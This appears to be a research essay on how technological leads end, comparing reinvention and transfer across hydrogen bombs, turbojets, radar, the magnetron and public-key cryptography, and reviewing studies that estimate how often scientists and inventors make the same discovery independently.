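Some evidence points the other way. Gorelik relies on Beria's refusal to let Tamm see the intelligence in March 1949, but Goncharov found that Beria changed his mind a year later and had the 1948 material sent to Tamm's institute for Tamm to read. Tamm was Sakharov's supervisor, and the two worked together at the weapons laboratory from April 1950. Goncharov also thinks a June 1949 work plan shows that Sakharov already knew the methods of lighting the Tube that Fuchs had described. The plan mentions an auxiliary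 charge but not radiation, so it doesn't settle the matter. Viktor Adamskii, who worked for Zeldovich, remembered Zeldovich bursting into his office to announce that they should release the radiation from the first stage, but that could have happened whether Zeldovich or Sakharov had the idea first.

The only document from the time that deals with credit is a report that Sakharov and Romanov signed in August 1954. They attributed the principles to the joint efforts of the two theoretical groups and named Zeldovich, Trutnev and Sakharov.

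### Did it grow out of the Layer Cake?

Wellerstein and Geist focus more on what the team was already working on than on who had the idea. The Layer Cake's main weakness was that chemical explosives could not compress it enough. A designer who had spent more than four years on that problem would naturally look for a stronger explosive, and the strongest available was an atomic bomb. The second stage in the January 1954 sketch is labelled as a Layer Cake. The Soviet two-stage bomb was therefore an improvement on an existing Soviet weapon, while the Americans had arrived at theirs through work on the Classical Super.

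This account explains more of the evidence than the others do. It fits Sakharov's suggestion of 1949, the plans of 1952 and 1953, and the speed with which the laboratory built the bomb once it had the principle. It also explains why the Soviet Union could succeed without the accidents that Bethe thought had been essential in America. But it does not explain the last step. In January 1954 the team had the Layer Cake, the atomic bomb and the casing, and still planned to use gas. In the next three months, somebody either had a new idea or remembered an old report.

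Even the two-stage arrangement may have had an outside source. The intelligence of 1945 included a document about a bomb in which one atomic explosion would compress and set off a second sphere of fission fuel, though it didn't indicate how. Zeldovich had clearance for the early documents, as did David Frank-Kamenetskii, who helped draw up another two-stage plan in 1953. Goncharov calls that plan original, and there is no evidence that the document inspired it.

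American writers now mostly accept that the Soviet discovery was independent. Chadwick, a senior manager at Los Alamos, says so, and so does the biographical memoir *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019), which credits Sakharov and Zeldovich together. Neither argues the point in detail.

### What "independent" can mean here

The most likely account combines several of these explanations. Work on the Layer Cake led the Soviet team to the idea of a two-stage bomb, the Bravo test convinced them that such a bomb could work, and one or more of them then realized that radiation from the first stage could compress the second. Whether Fuchs's report helped with that realization depends on what Zeldovich remembered of it in the spring of 1954, and he left no account of that.

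Sakharov may have made the discovery completely independently, but the Soviet Union as a whole did not, because it had possessed a description of radiation implosion since 1948 and at least one of the people involved had read it. Under the definitions used for the turbojet and radar, the two-stage bomb is a case of reinvention with a hint and with news of success. It does not count as transfer, because there is no evidence that the Soviet Union obtained the American design of 1951. The idea of the Layer Cake was more independent, since its inventors had not seen the intelligence when they thought of it and the Americans had never built such a bomb, although the method of compressing it came from the copied atomic bomb.

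In both cases espionage affected the decision to do the work more than the work itself. The 1948 report led the government to set up Tamm's group, which produced the Layer Cake. Public news had a similar effect. Truman's announcement turned a research project into a weapons programme, and the Mike and Bravo tests made it more urgent. If the Soviet Union had had no spies and had waited for Truman's announcement, the group would have started about 20 months later. That delay is a rough estimate of how much time the report saved on the Layer Cake. It can't simply be added to the three-year lead in two-stage bombs, because without Fuchs the Soviet Union might also have spent less time on the Tube.

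Soviet secrecy made the spies' information less useful. Tamm's group was working on compression in 1949, so it was better prepared than Zeldovich's to see why Fuchs's igniter mattered, but officials withheld the report from Tamm's group to protect the source. Gorelik calls this good luck for humanity because he believes Sakharov would have grasped the idea much sooner if he had read the report.

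## How leads ended across countries and technologies

Britain, China and France tested two-stage hydrogen bombs after the Soviet Union did, and all three knew before they succeeded that such a bomb would work. These cases, together with the turbojet, radar, the cavity magnetron, the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography, make up 25 pairs of leader and rival. The rival reinvented the technology in about two-thirds of the pairs, but the cases are famous ones, which probably makes reinvention look much more common than it is.

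### Three more hydrogen bombs

| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Time between them | Lag behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14 years 7 months |
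| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15 years 10 months |

The American lead over France lasted five times as long as the lead over the Soviet Union, mainly because France started so late. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) reports that the French authorities did not support research on the bomb until 1966, so France succeeded within three years of that support beginning. Britain took about 39 months from its Cabinet's decision in July 1954, and the United States took 33 months from Truman's announcement. The Soviet Union took almost six years from its order of February 1950, but it was building the Layer Cake for much of that time.

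Britain began with some of the same information as the Soviet Union, and both got it from Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos. He and a British colleague attended the conference on the Classical Super in April 1946. That August, the McMahon Act ended technical cooperation between the United States and Britain. When the British started work on their own hydrogen bomb in 1954, William Penney, who ran the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, proposed a design that used radiation to compress a later stage. But his staff had only a vague idea of how it would work and weren't sure how many stages it needed.

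Debris from the Soviet test of November 1955 showed British scientists that the Soviet bomb had two stages, and by April 1956 they had a design recognisably related to their later bombs. The theory that fallout revealed the secret therefore fits Britain better than the Soviet Union, although the debris that helped Britain was Soviet, not American.

*Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, disputes the British date. It argues that none of Britain's four tests in 1957 was a hydrogen bomb test "as we now understand it", and that the tests were partly meant to impress the United States. A stricter standard, requiring a bomb to get most of its energy from fusion, would move the British date to April 1958 and lengthen the lag by only five months. It would also exclude Mike, which got most of its energy from fission. In any case, the United States was impressed and resumed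 nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958.

French scientists wanted to start on a hydrogen bomb as soon as they had tested an atomic one. Pierre Billaud, who directed their design laboratory at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, recalls that the defence ministry refused every request for money. The war in Algeria was expensive, and the ministry thought fission bombs were good enough for its aircraft and submarines.

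By 1965 the staff of Billaud's laboratory knew which fuel hydrogen bombs used, and they had learned the rough sizes, weights and yields of American weapons in Europe from tips and magazines. They had far better computers than the Americans had in the late 1940s. But they didn't know how to use this information, and at first they did not think of separating the bomb into two stages.

In early 1967 an engineer noticed something in a computer calculation that he could not explain, and a colleague recognised it as compression by radiation. That April another member of the laboratory, Michel Carayol, worked out how to use the effect in a bomb and wrote a short paper. Few of his colleagues were interested, and Billaud admits the design looked too strange to him. In early September the research director scheduled the design for testing in the summer of 1968, along with two devices of a different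 kind.

Two weeks later the French military attaché in London brought back a tip from William Cook, who had managed Britain's hydrogen bomb work. The tip was brief, but the deputy head of the French weapons programme saw at once that it matched Carayol's design. Within days the programme had switched to that design, while preparing another device in case the British were misleading the French. Billaud and Journé think the British government approved the tip hoping that President de Gaulle would let Britain join the Common Market. De Gaulle vetoed British membership anyway.

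Billaud and Journé argue that Cook's tip helped the French decide which of their own ideas to back. Their case is stronger than that of accounts in which the tip led the French to the right approach, because Carayol's paper was already five months old and another senior member of the laboratory gave a similar account of its origin. Billaud had an interest in the French getting credit, but he openly admits that he failed to see the design's value. The tip probably saved some time, though it is hard to say how much, because the French had already planned to test Carayol's design in 1968.

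China is the hardest case to classify. It went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country, on its sixth nuclear test. It may have had outside help, or its government may have made the hydrogen bomb a priority from the start. Billaud and Journé say, without giving evidence, that Chinese scientists began with the same unsuccessful approach as everybody else. If true, this would suggest that they didn't have a finished design. By 1967 China certainly knew, as the whole world did, that other countries had built hydrogen bombs, but the dates alone can't show whether it knew anything more.

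### A stolen bomb and a rediscovered cipher

The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 is the clearest case of theft among these technologies. Wellerstein and Geist call it a "Sovietized" copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and credit Fuchs and two other spies in the Manhattan Project, Ted Hall and David Greenglass. But they conclude that secrecy forced each country to reinvent the hydrogen bomb to some degree.

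Even with the stolen American design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb. Britain needed more than seven, although British scientists had worked on the American bomb. It took longer partly because the British government did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947. Britain also had to build reactors and a plant to separate plutonium. A stolen design shortens the design work but not the construction of such facilities.

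Developing public-key cryptography required no factories. GCHQ had the general idea by 1970, about six years before American academics published it. Its lead was two years for the Diffie–Hellman method and about four for the Rivest–Shamir–Adleman (RSA) method. Nothing leaked from GCHQ to the academics, but secrecy preserved its lead for only a few years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that because mathematical inventions like these don't require new physical infrastructure, they may be closer to AI than weapons are. The comparison works better for the ideas behind AI than for the computers needed to train it.

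### Twenty-five leads

The table includes every pair in these cases that has usable dates for both sides. The lag is the time from the leader's first working version to the rival's, or to the date the rival received one. For radar, it is the time between the first working pulse sets. For Japan's turbojet, it ends with the purchase of a licence. For the layered bomb, it is the time between the dates when each side had the idea, because the United States never built one. "Nothing known" means there is no good evidence that the rival learned anything from the leader.

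| Technology | Leader → rival | Lag | What the rival had from others | How the lead ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbojet | Britain → Germany | −1 to 5 months | Hint | Reinvention |
| Turbojet | Britain → United States | 4½ years | Engine and drawings | Gift |
| Turbojet | Germany → Japan | About 7 years | Production licence | Sale |
| Turbojet | Germany → France and Soviet Union (2 pairs) | About 8 years | German engines | Capture |
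| Radar | United States → Germany and Britain (2 pairs) | 5 to 6 months | Nothing known | Reinvention |
| Radar | United States → Italy, Netherlands and Soviet Union (3 pairs) | 2 to 4 years | Nothing known | Reinvention |
| Radar | United States → France | 4 to 5 years | Hint | Reinvention |
| Radar | United States → Japan | 6 to 7 years | Nothing known | Reinvention |
| Radar | Britain → South Africa | 4½ years | Official briefing | Gift |
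| Cavity magnetron | Soviet Union → Japan and Britain (2 pairs) | 2 to 4 years | Nothing known | Reinvention |
| Cavity magnetron | Britain → United States | 7 months | Tube and drawings | Gift |
| Cavity magnetron | Britain → Germany | 3 years | Tube from a crashed bomber | Capture |
| Layered hydrogen bomb | United States → Soviet Union | About 2 years | Nothing known about the layers | Reinvention |
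| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States → Soviet Union | 3 years | Hint and news of success | Reinvention |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States → Britain | 5 years | Hint and news of success | Reinvention |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States → China | 14½ years | News of success, perhaps more | Unclear |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States → France | Almost 16 years | Hint and news of success | Reinvention |
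| Atomic bomb | United States → Soviet Union | 4 years | Design | Espionage |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ → Diffie and Hellman | 2 years | Nothing known | Reinvention |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ → Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | About 4 years | Nothing known from GCHQ | Reinvention |

Sixteen of the 25 leads ended by reinvention, eight ended by transfer, and the China case is unclassified. Of the eight transfers, three were gifts, one was a sale, three were captures and only one was espionage. Spies were active in some of the other cases, most obviously the Soviet hydrogen bomb, but they did not obtain a usable design.

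Several of these classifications are debatable. Five of the rivals that reinvented a technology had outside information that might have mattered more than it appears. Von Ohain had read a Whittle patent. French engineers visited British radar laboratories in 1939, the year their own pulse radar first worked. The Soviet, British and French designers of two-stage bombs all had some kind of hint. The role of outside information may be overstated for South Africa, whose briefing may have been closer to a hint than a design, and for Germany, which had patents on cavity magnetrons before it captured a British one.

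| How to count | Reinvention | Transfer | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| All doubtful cases, and China, as transfer | 11 | 14 | 0 |
| All doubtful cases, and China, as reinvention | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Original classification, without radar | 9 | 7 | 1 |

Reinvention therefore accounts for 44 to 76 per cent of the pairs, depending on how the doubtful cases are classified. Radar has a large effect on this share because it supplies seven of the 16 reinventions. Those seven aren't really separate pieces of evidence, because the countries all faced the same threat and started from the same published physics.

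The median lag is about three years for the reinventions and four and a half for the transfers. This difference doesn't show that reinvention is quicker than copying, because most of the reinventors were already working on the problem when the leader solved it, whereas some countries that received a technology had made little effort to develop it. Copying could be very fast once it began, as with the first American jet.

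Most of the reinventors were also not trying to catch up, because they didn't know that anyone was ahead. Only the builders of the two-stage bombs clearly knew that someone else had succeeded, though the French radar engineers may have known too. These cases better show what happens when a rival sets out to match a known achievement, but there are very few of them, and their lags range from three years to almost 16.

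### Bostrom's technology races

Bostrom compiled a table of six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important and estimated the gap between the first country and the second. The last column below adds the third country from his table.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
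| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | Britain, 1968 (bought) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | Britain, 1979 |

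Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The average is about 26 months, but the gaps vary too much for it to be very informative. He also notes that the second country often benefited from espionage and published information, so the gaps don't show how long reinvention takes.

His gaps measure the first country's lead over its nearest follower. The Soviet Union was only a month ahead of the United States in human spaceflight but 42 years ahead of China, so the length of a lead depends on which rival the leader is worried about. The two superpowers were also unusually well matched and spent enormous sums competing with each other, so a gap between less equal rivals would probably be longer.

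Leaders often give up their leads willingly. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with a new technology will usually sell or lease it, because a technology is more useful when more people can use it. He expects sharing even in wartime, though mostly within coalitions. Four of the eight transfers in these cases were voluntary, and in all four the recipient was an ally or a member of the same empire or commonwealth, which fits his view fairly well.

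### Is copying getting harder?

Bostrom suggests that a rival can fall so far behind that it can no longer absorb the leader's advances. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that something like this has happened with modern weapons. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American jet fighters, despite having better access to foreign technology than Germany had. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. In an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), they conclude that industrial espionage and reverse engineering are much less useful than they used to be.

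Their explanation is that small faults can ruin a complex machine. In an article for War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects in every thousand lines. At that rate a million lines would contain 5,900 defects, and a modern fighter has millions. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. Stolen plans show an engineer what the finished machine should look like, but finding and fixing the faults takes experience.

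The turbojet gives this argument some support. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all got their first jet engines from other countries, but in 2019, after decades of making jet engines, China still could not match the best American ones. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the argument in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), where the Gillis also replied.

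If the Gillis are right, leads should last longer, but that doesn't imply that reinvention becomes more important than theft. A rival without the plans has to design the machine as well as find and fix the same thousands of faults, so complexity slows both routes. Complexity could even make theft relatively more attractive, if the plans still save some of the work.

The argument also applies mainly to things a thief has to manufacture. A finished computer program is much closer to a finished product than an engine drawing is, because it already includes the results of the debugging, and someone who steals it can run it without repeating that work. Bostrom made this point about AI, noting that a thief could send an AI system over a network or carry it away on a portable drive.

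### Why famous cases overstate reinvention

The turbojet and radar are famous partly because several countries invented them at about the same time, so a sample that starts with such cases is bound to contain a lot of reinvention. The table also leaves out rivals that never got the technology, because a pair only qualified if both sides had a date for getting it.

Germany and Japan both had atomic research programmes during the Second World War, but neither built a bomb, so neither ended the American lead by inventing one independently. Most failures are less well known, because when a government or company closes an unsuccessful project, few people have any reason to write its history. Even among the ten countries in Bostrom's table, only three had launched a person into space by 2014.

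Secrets that rivals never rediscovered are also missing. Bostrom reports that China kept silk-making secret for more than two thousand years. By one account, which he warns may be too good to be true, a Japanese expedition ended the monopoly in about AD 300 by capturing silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls who knew the craft. Rivals could not have made silk through ingenuity alone, because they also needed the silkworms.

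A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 organisations each have a technical secret and one capable rival. After 20 years, the rivals have reinvented 20 of the secrets and obtained 10 by transfer, and the other 70 leads are intact. A historian who studied only the leads that had ended would find that two-thirds ended by reinvention, the same share as among the 24 classified pairs. But any given secret had only a one in five chance of being reinvented within 20 years.

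The opposite error is also possible. A leader may believe its lead is intact when a rival has secretly solved the problem. If GCHQ had never disclosed its work, historians would have recorded public-key cryptography as an American invention rather than a case of reinvention.

A lead could also end in more than one way. The Soviet Union captured German turbojets in 1945, then bought better British ones in 1947. Britain worked out its own hydrogen bomb, which helped it regain American cooperation the following year. Excluding cases where transfer came first would also bias the answer, because rivals may be more likely to steal or buy what they find hardest to invent.

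To measure a true base rate, researchers would need a list of secrets drawn up before anyone knew what became of them. One possible source is the patent applications that governments have ordered inventors to keep secret. Each is dated and describes the invention in detail, so researchers could look for the same invention in later publications and patents. They would also have to choose the rivals in advance, selecting those with the money, skills and motive to try. They could then follow each secret and rival for the same number of years, recording all the information the rival received, when it first had a working version, and whether it gave up. The count would include leads that were still intact at the end.

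Even this would miss rivals that succeeded in secret, at least until their archives opened, and it would cover only the kinds of technology that governments choose to classify. But unlike the 25 pairs, it could show how often capable rivals that wanted a secret worked it out for themselves, and how long it took them.

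## How often scientists and inventors find the same thing

Nobody has followed a complete list of state secrets to see how many of them rivals worked out. But sociologists and economists have spent a century counting how often scientists and inventors find the same thing independently. Their estimates range from about one patent in 5,000 to "almost all" significant technologies, partly because important discoveries are made independently much more often than ordinary ones, and partly because the researchers chose to count different things.

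### Lists of coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. A reviewer explained in *Social Change* in 1924 that Ogburn thought the existing culture supplies the materials and ideas for an invention, so a genius only produces what the age was going to produce anyway. Critics attacked the list as vague about what made two discoveries the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

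By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had more than 260 cases of a discovery being made more than once. He thought the discoveries with only one discoverer needed explaining, because "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Most people assumed that one person makes each discovery, and tried to explain the coincidences instead. Many findings of the chemist Henry Cavendish, for example, remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton also took scientists' anxiety about being first as a sign that single discoveries were really "forestalled multiples", which somebody else would have made if they hadn't stopped on hearing the news.

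No evidence could count against Merton's hypothesis, because whenever a discovery has only one discoverer, a defender can say that rivals would have made it later. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

Merton was more careful in 1963, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. He warned that a government that funded only one team per problem to avoid duplication might not get the discovery.

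A list of multiples also can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples, because that depends on how many discoveries the list was drawn from. Merton's cases would make up nearly all discoveries if the total were 300, but fewer than one in a thousand if it were 300,000.

### What chance alone would produce

The Poisson distribution gives the odds of a rare event happening no times, once, twice and so on, when it has many independent opportunities to happen. Suppose that on average *m* people would independently make a certain discovery in some period. The chance that nobody makes it is e^−m, where e is about 2.718, and the chance that exactly one person does is m × e^−m. Whatever is left is the chance of a multiple. Since nobody can count the discoveries that nobody made, the share of multiples has to be a share of the discoveries that somebody did make:

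share of multiples = (1 − e^−m − m × e^−m) ÷ (1 − e^−m)

| Out of 1,000 possible discoveries | m = 1 | m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes it | 368 | 905 |
| One person makes it | 368 | 90 |
| Two or more make it | 264 | 5 |
| Multiples as a share of discoveries made | 42% | 5% |

At m = 1, when each possible discovery is made once on average, multiples (discoveries made independently by two or more people) are common, yet more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. So even a long list of multiples doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable.

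The owner of a secret needs to know the chance that somebody else has it too. At m = 1, 1,000 possible discoveries have 1,000 discoverers on average, and only 368 of those discoverers are alone. The chance that someone else has made the same discovery is therefore 63 per cent for each discoverer, although only 42 per cent of the discoveries made are multiples. At m = 0.1, a discoverer's chance is about 10 per cent.

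The model assumes that every discovery has the same *m*, that one person's success doesn't affect anyone else's, and that nobody gives up after hearing that a rival has finished. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the first causes the most trouble. A list of multiples contains no discoveries with one discoverer or none, so anyone fitting the model to it has to use the ratio of triples to doubles. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is *m* ÷ 3, so one triple for every three doubles implies that *m* is 1.

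Suppose instead that there are 900 obscure problems with an *m* of 0.1 and 100 famous ones with an *m* of 2. The resulting list would have about 31 doubles and 18 triples, almost all from the famous problems. Fitting a single Poisson distribution to it would give an *m* of about 1.75 and an estimate that 17 per cent of the problems went unsolved, when the true figure would be 83 per cent.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compiled the largest list, with 1,434 multiples. It took him a decade of manual searching, according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025). Ogburn and Merton had read multiples as a sign that the times make discoveries inevitable. Simonton thought chance could explain them, since a Poisson process produces doubles and triples without making any particular discovery certain. Other sociologists, including Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner, gave more weight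 to communication between scientists. Simonton then simulated several versions of the model, adding communication and differences in difficulty. The versions produced the same distribution of doubles, triples and larger multiples, but different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. Historical lists therefore can't settle the argument, and they don't include the number of discoveries nobody made, which the owner of a secret would need to judge how safe it is.

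### Counts that start from all the research

A better method is to start with everything a field produced and see how much of it someone else also found independently. Clancy has collected several attempts to do this.

In a 1966 survey, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. Sixty-three per cent said yes. That figure covers whole careers, so we can learn little from it about any one discovery, but 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes they were on average halfway through, and doubles this to get about 2.5 per cent per project.

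Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where they could also observe teams that were beaten to publication. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they normally have to deposit each result in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they can publish it. The archive usually keeps the result confidential until publication, so it contains finished work by teams that didn't yet know they had a rival. Between 1999 and 2017, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins. This is probably the most reliable of the estimates because the archive covers almost the whole field, though it misses teams that gave up before they had anything to deposit.

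Painter and colleagues found 3,488 technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers kept using. Of these, 197, or 5.6 per cent, appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more plausible, since the same author may have written both papers. A new word is also a rough stand-in for a discovery, because two people can borrow the same term from another field and do different things with it.

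Bikard used citations to find "idea twins", his term for pairs of papers that report the same idea. If later authors keep citing two papers side by side in the same brackets, they probably credit both with the same idea. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers. Many had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is how editors often acknowledge simultaneous discoveries. He writes in INSEAD Knowledge that he also scored each pair on four measures of similarity, so that other researchers can decide how alike two papers must be to count as twins.

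The total comes to fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers, but this isn't a true rate, because nobody knows how many of the 29.3 million papers could have qualified. A pair counted only if both papers had at least five citations and Bikard could read the full text of at least three papers that cited them together.

### What patents show

Under the old first-to-invent rule, the American patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two parties claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of these were true cases of independent invention, they would equal only about 0.02 per cent of the 6.3 million successful applications from the period. But a case reached a decision only if both inventors applied for patents at about the same time and neither dropped out early, so the figure must miss most of the people who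 had the same idea.

Rejected applications give a much higher number. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, and found that examiners later cited about 14 per cent of them as a reason for rejecting somebody else's application as not new. Many of these rejections were minor, because applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow their claims. Using data from another study, Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of the rejections were serious enough to make the application fail, which means that somebody reinvented at most about 8 per cent of the patents within roughly ten years.

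He rightly puts little weight on this figure. Some of the later applicants may have read the earlier patent and tried to patent a variation of it, which would make 8 per cent too high. Other inventors must have found the earlier patent in a search and never applied, which would make it too low.

Lück and colleagues studied what happened when the patent office began publishing applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Earlier publication reduced the number of new applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15 per cent. Some inventors had evidently been duplicating work they could not have known about, but most of the overlap continued after they could have looked up the earlier work.

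Patent lawsuits are another possible source of evidence, though a weaker one than they first appear. Christopher Cotropia and Mark Lemley found that patent owners who sue seldom accuse the defendant of copying, which suggests that most defendants came up with the technology themselves. But an owner can win without proving copying, so they often have little reason to allege it. A patent can also cover a broad range of products, so a defendant may infringe it with something the owner never thought of.

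### Famous inventions and breakthroughs

Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that separate teams invented almost all of them at the same time or nearly so. He thinks the exceptions are often accidents that nobody had set out to invent.

Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, got a lower figure by starting from a list of inventions instead of known coincidences. He took about 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline. For each one, he looked for other people who had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one such person for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent). For 72 of them (38 per cent), somebody else had succeeded or come close. The share changed little from decade to decade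 or between types of invention, such as chemical and mechanical ones.

The 38 per cent figure is more useful for judging how leads end, because a description of an invention isn't enough to let a country use it. In 1926 Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor, more than twenty years before Bell Laboratories tried to patent one. Potter counts this as a multiple, but thinks Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working transistor with the materials of his time.

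Potter tried to leave out rivals who had copied. He excluded Thomas Hancock, for example, who developed a process for vulcanising rubber after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But he generally believed historians who said that two inventors were independent, and he admits that some of his classifications are judgement calls. A closer look at the sources would probably lower his figure. He counts von Ohain's jet engine as simply independent of Whittle's, but the sources cast some doubt on that.

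Li and colleagues looked for multiple discoveries among scientific breakthroughs. They screened more than 40 million journal articles using the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite an article without also citing the work it built on. They selected 12,564 articles with high scores and at least 100 citations, and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier paper. By this test, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made a multiple discovery in the 1930s, because each reformulated results by Kurt Gödel.

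A few of the earlier papers had far more successors than a Poisson distribution would predict. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in the Protein Data Bank. This is a good reason to reject a model in which every discovery has the same *m*, and it is roughly what we would expect if some problems attracted many more people than others.

They also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but this doesn't follow, because their method finds groups of successes and, like the older lists, can't detect breakthroughs that nobody made. The method also doesn't establish that the discoveries were independent. They treat the 1953 paper on DNA by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished results.

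The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) notes that if one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, every later author who cites both lowers the citing paper's score. For some papers, one missing citation can move the index from its lowest possible value to its highest.

### Why the estimates differ

| Researchers | What counted as the same discovery | Time allowed | Share with another discoverer |
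|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Two patent claims in a formal dispute | Applications close together | 0.02% at most |
| Hagstrom | Whatever the scientist thought was the same | One project | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Work on closely related proteins | Until the first team published | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | The same new word | One year | 5.6%, probably less |
| Clancy, from patent rejections | An application that failed because of an earlier patent | About ten years | 8% at most |
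| Potter | A rival invention that worked or nearly worked | No fixed limit | 38% |

The estimates rise as the researchers allow more time and accept looser matches. A patent dispute requires two nearly identical claims, while Potter counts two engines with quite different designs as a match if they do the same job. His standard is closer to what matters for a military lead, because a government that wants a bomb doesn't care whether its design resembles another country's.

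The importance of a discovery probably makes a larger difference. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Scientists could largely predict which proteins would matter, and more of them worked on those.

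All the estimates miss people who stopped when they heard that a rival had published, and nobody records how close those people were to finishing. People who have nearly finished tend to carry on. Most of the scooped biologists in Hill and Stein's study published anyway, and received only about 20 per cent fewer citations than those who published first.

Publishing a discovery only stops people from repeating it if they know about the publication. *Pity the Scientist Who Discovers the Discovered* (Kolata, 2006) describes researchers who published a paper on how a random investor could outperform professional stock pickers, then learned that others had made the same discovery at least 16 times since the 1950s. None of the rediscoverers had realised their work wasn't original.

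Hidden communication pushes the estimates in the other direction. Scientists talk at conferences, review each other's papers and hire each other's students, so two papers that look independent may share a source that neither mentions. *Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) notes that the concept is partly meant to convey how much discoveries depend on continual exchange between scientists. This exchange makes multiples in open science poor evidence of what a rival would find if it were cut off from other scientists.

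### From scientists to rival states

Wars have provided a rough test of what happens when scientists stop communicating. The First World War delayed enemy journals by more than a year and ended most international conferences. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and that the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike every year until the war ended. This suggests that parallel discovery depends partly on communication, since otherwise the two sides should have gone on finding the same things.

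The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for much longer. Clancy recounts that Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When the Soviet Union opened up, he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that researchers there had done a lot of work on such problems. But Borjas and Doran found no clear sign that the sudden arrival of Soviet ideas transformed American mathematics. One possible reason is that the Americans had already found the most important of those ideas themselves.

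These mathematicians were free to work on whatever interested them. But a government that fears a rival's weapon can order its scientists to work on it, and has no reason to stop when the rival succeeds, because it gains nothing from knowing that somebody else has a hydrogen bomb. News of a rival's programme usually makes its own more urgent, as Truman's announcement did in Moscow in 1950. Merton's forestalled rivals drop out of the scientific record, but in a military race they would still be working.

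Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody making a discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. If the annual chance is 10 per cent, which he suggests is possible for important ideas, that figure falls to 12 per cent. These calculations assume a constant annual chance, but he warns that it could rise as related knowledge accumulates, or fall as researchers lose interest in the subject.

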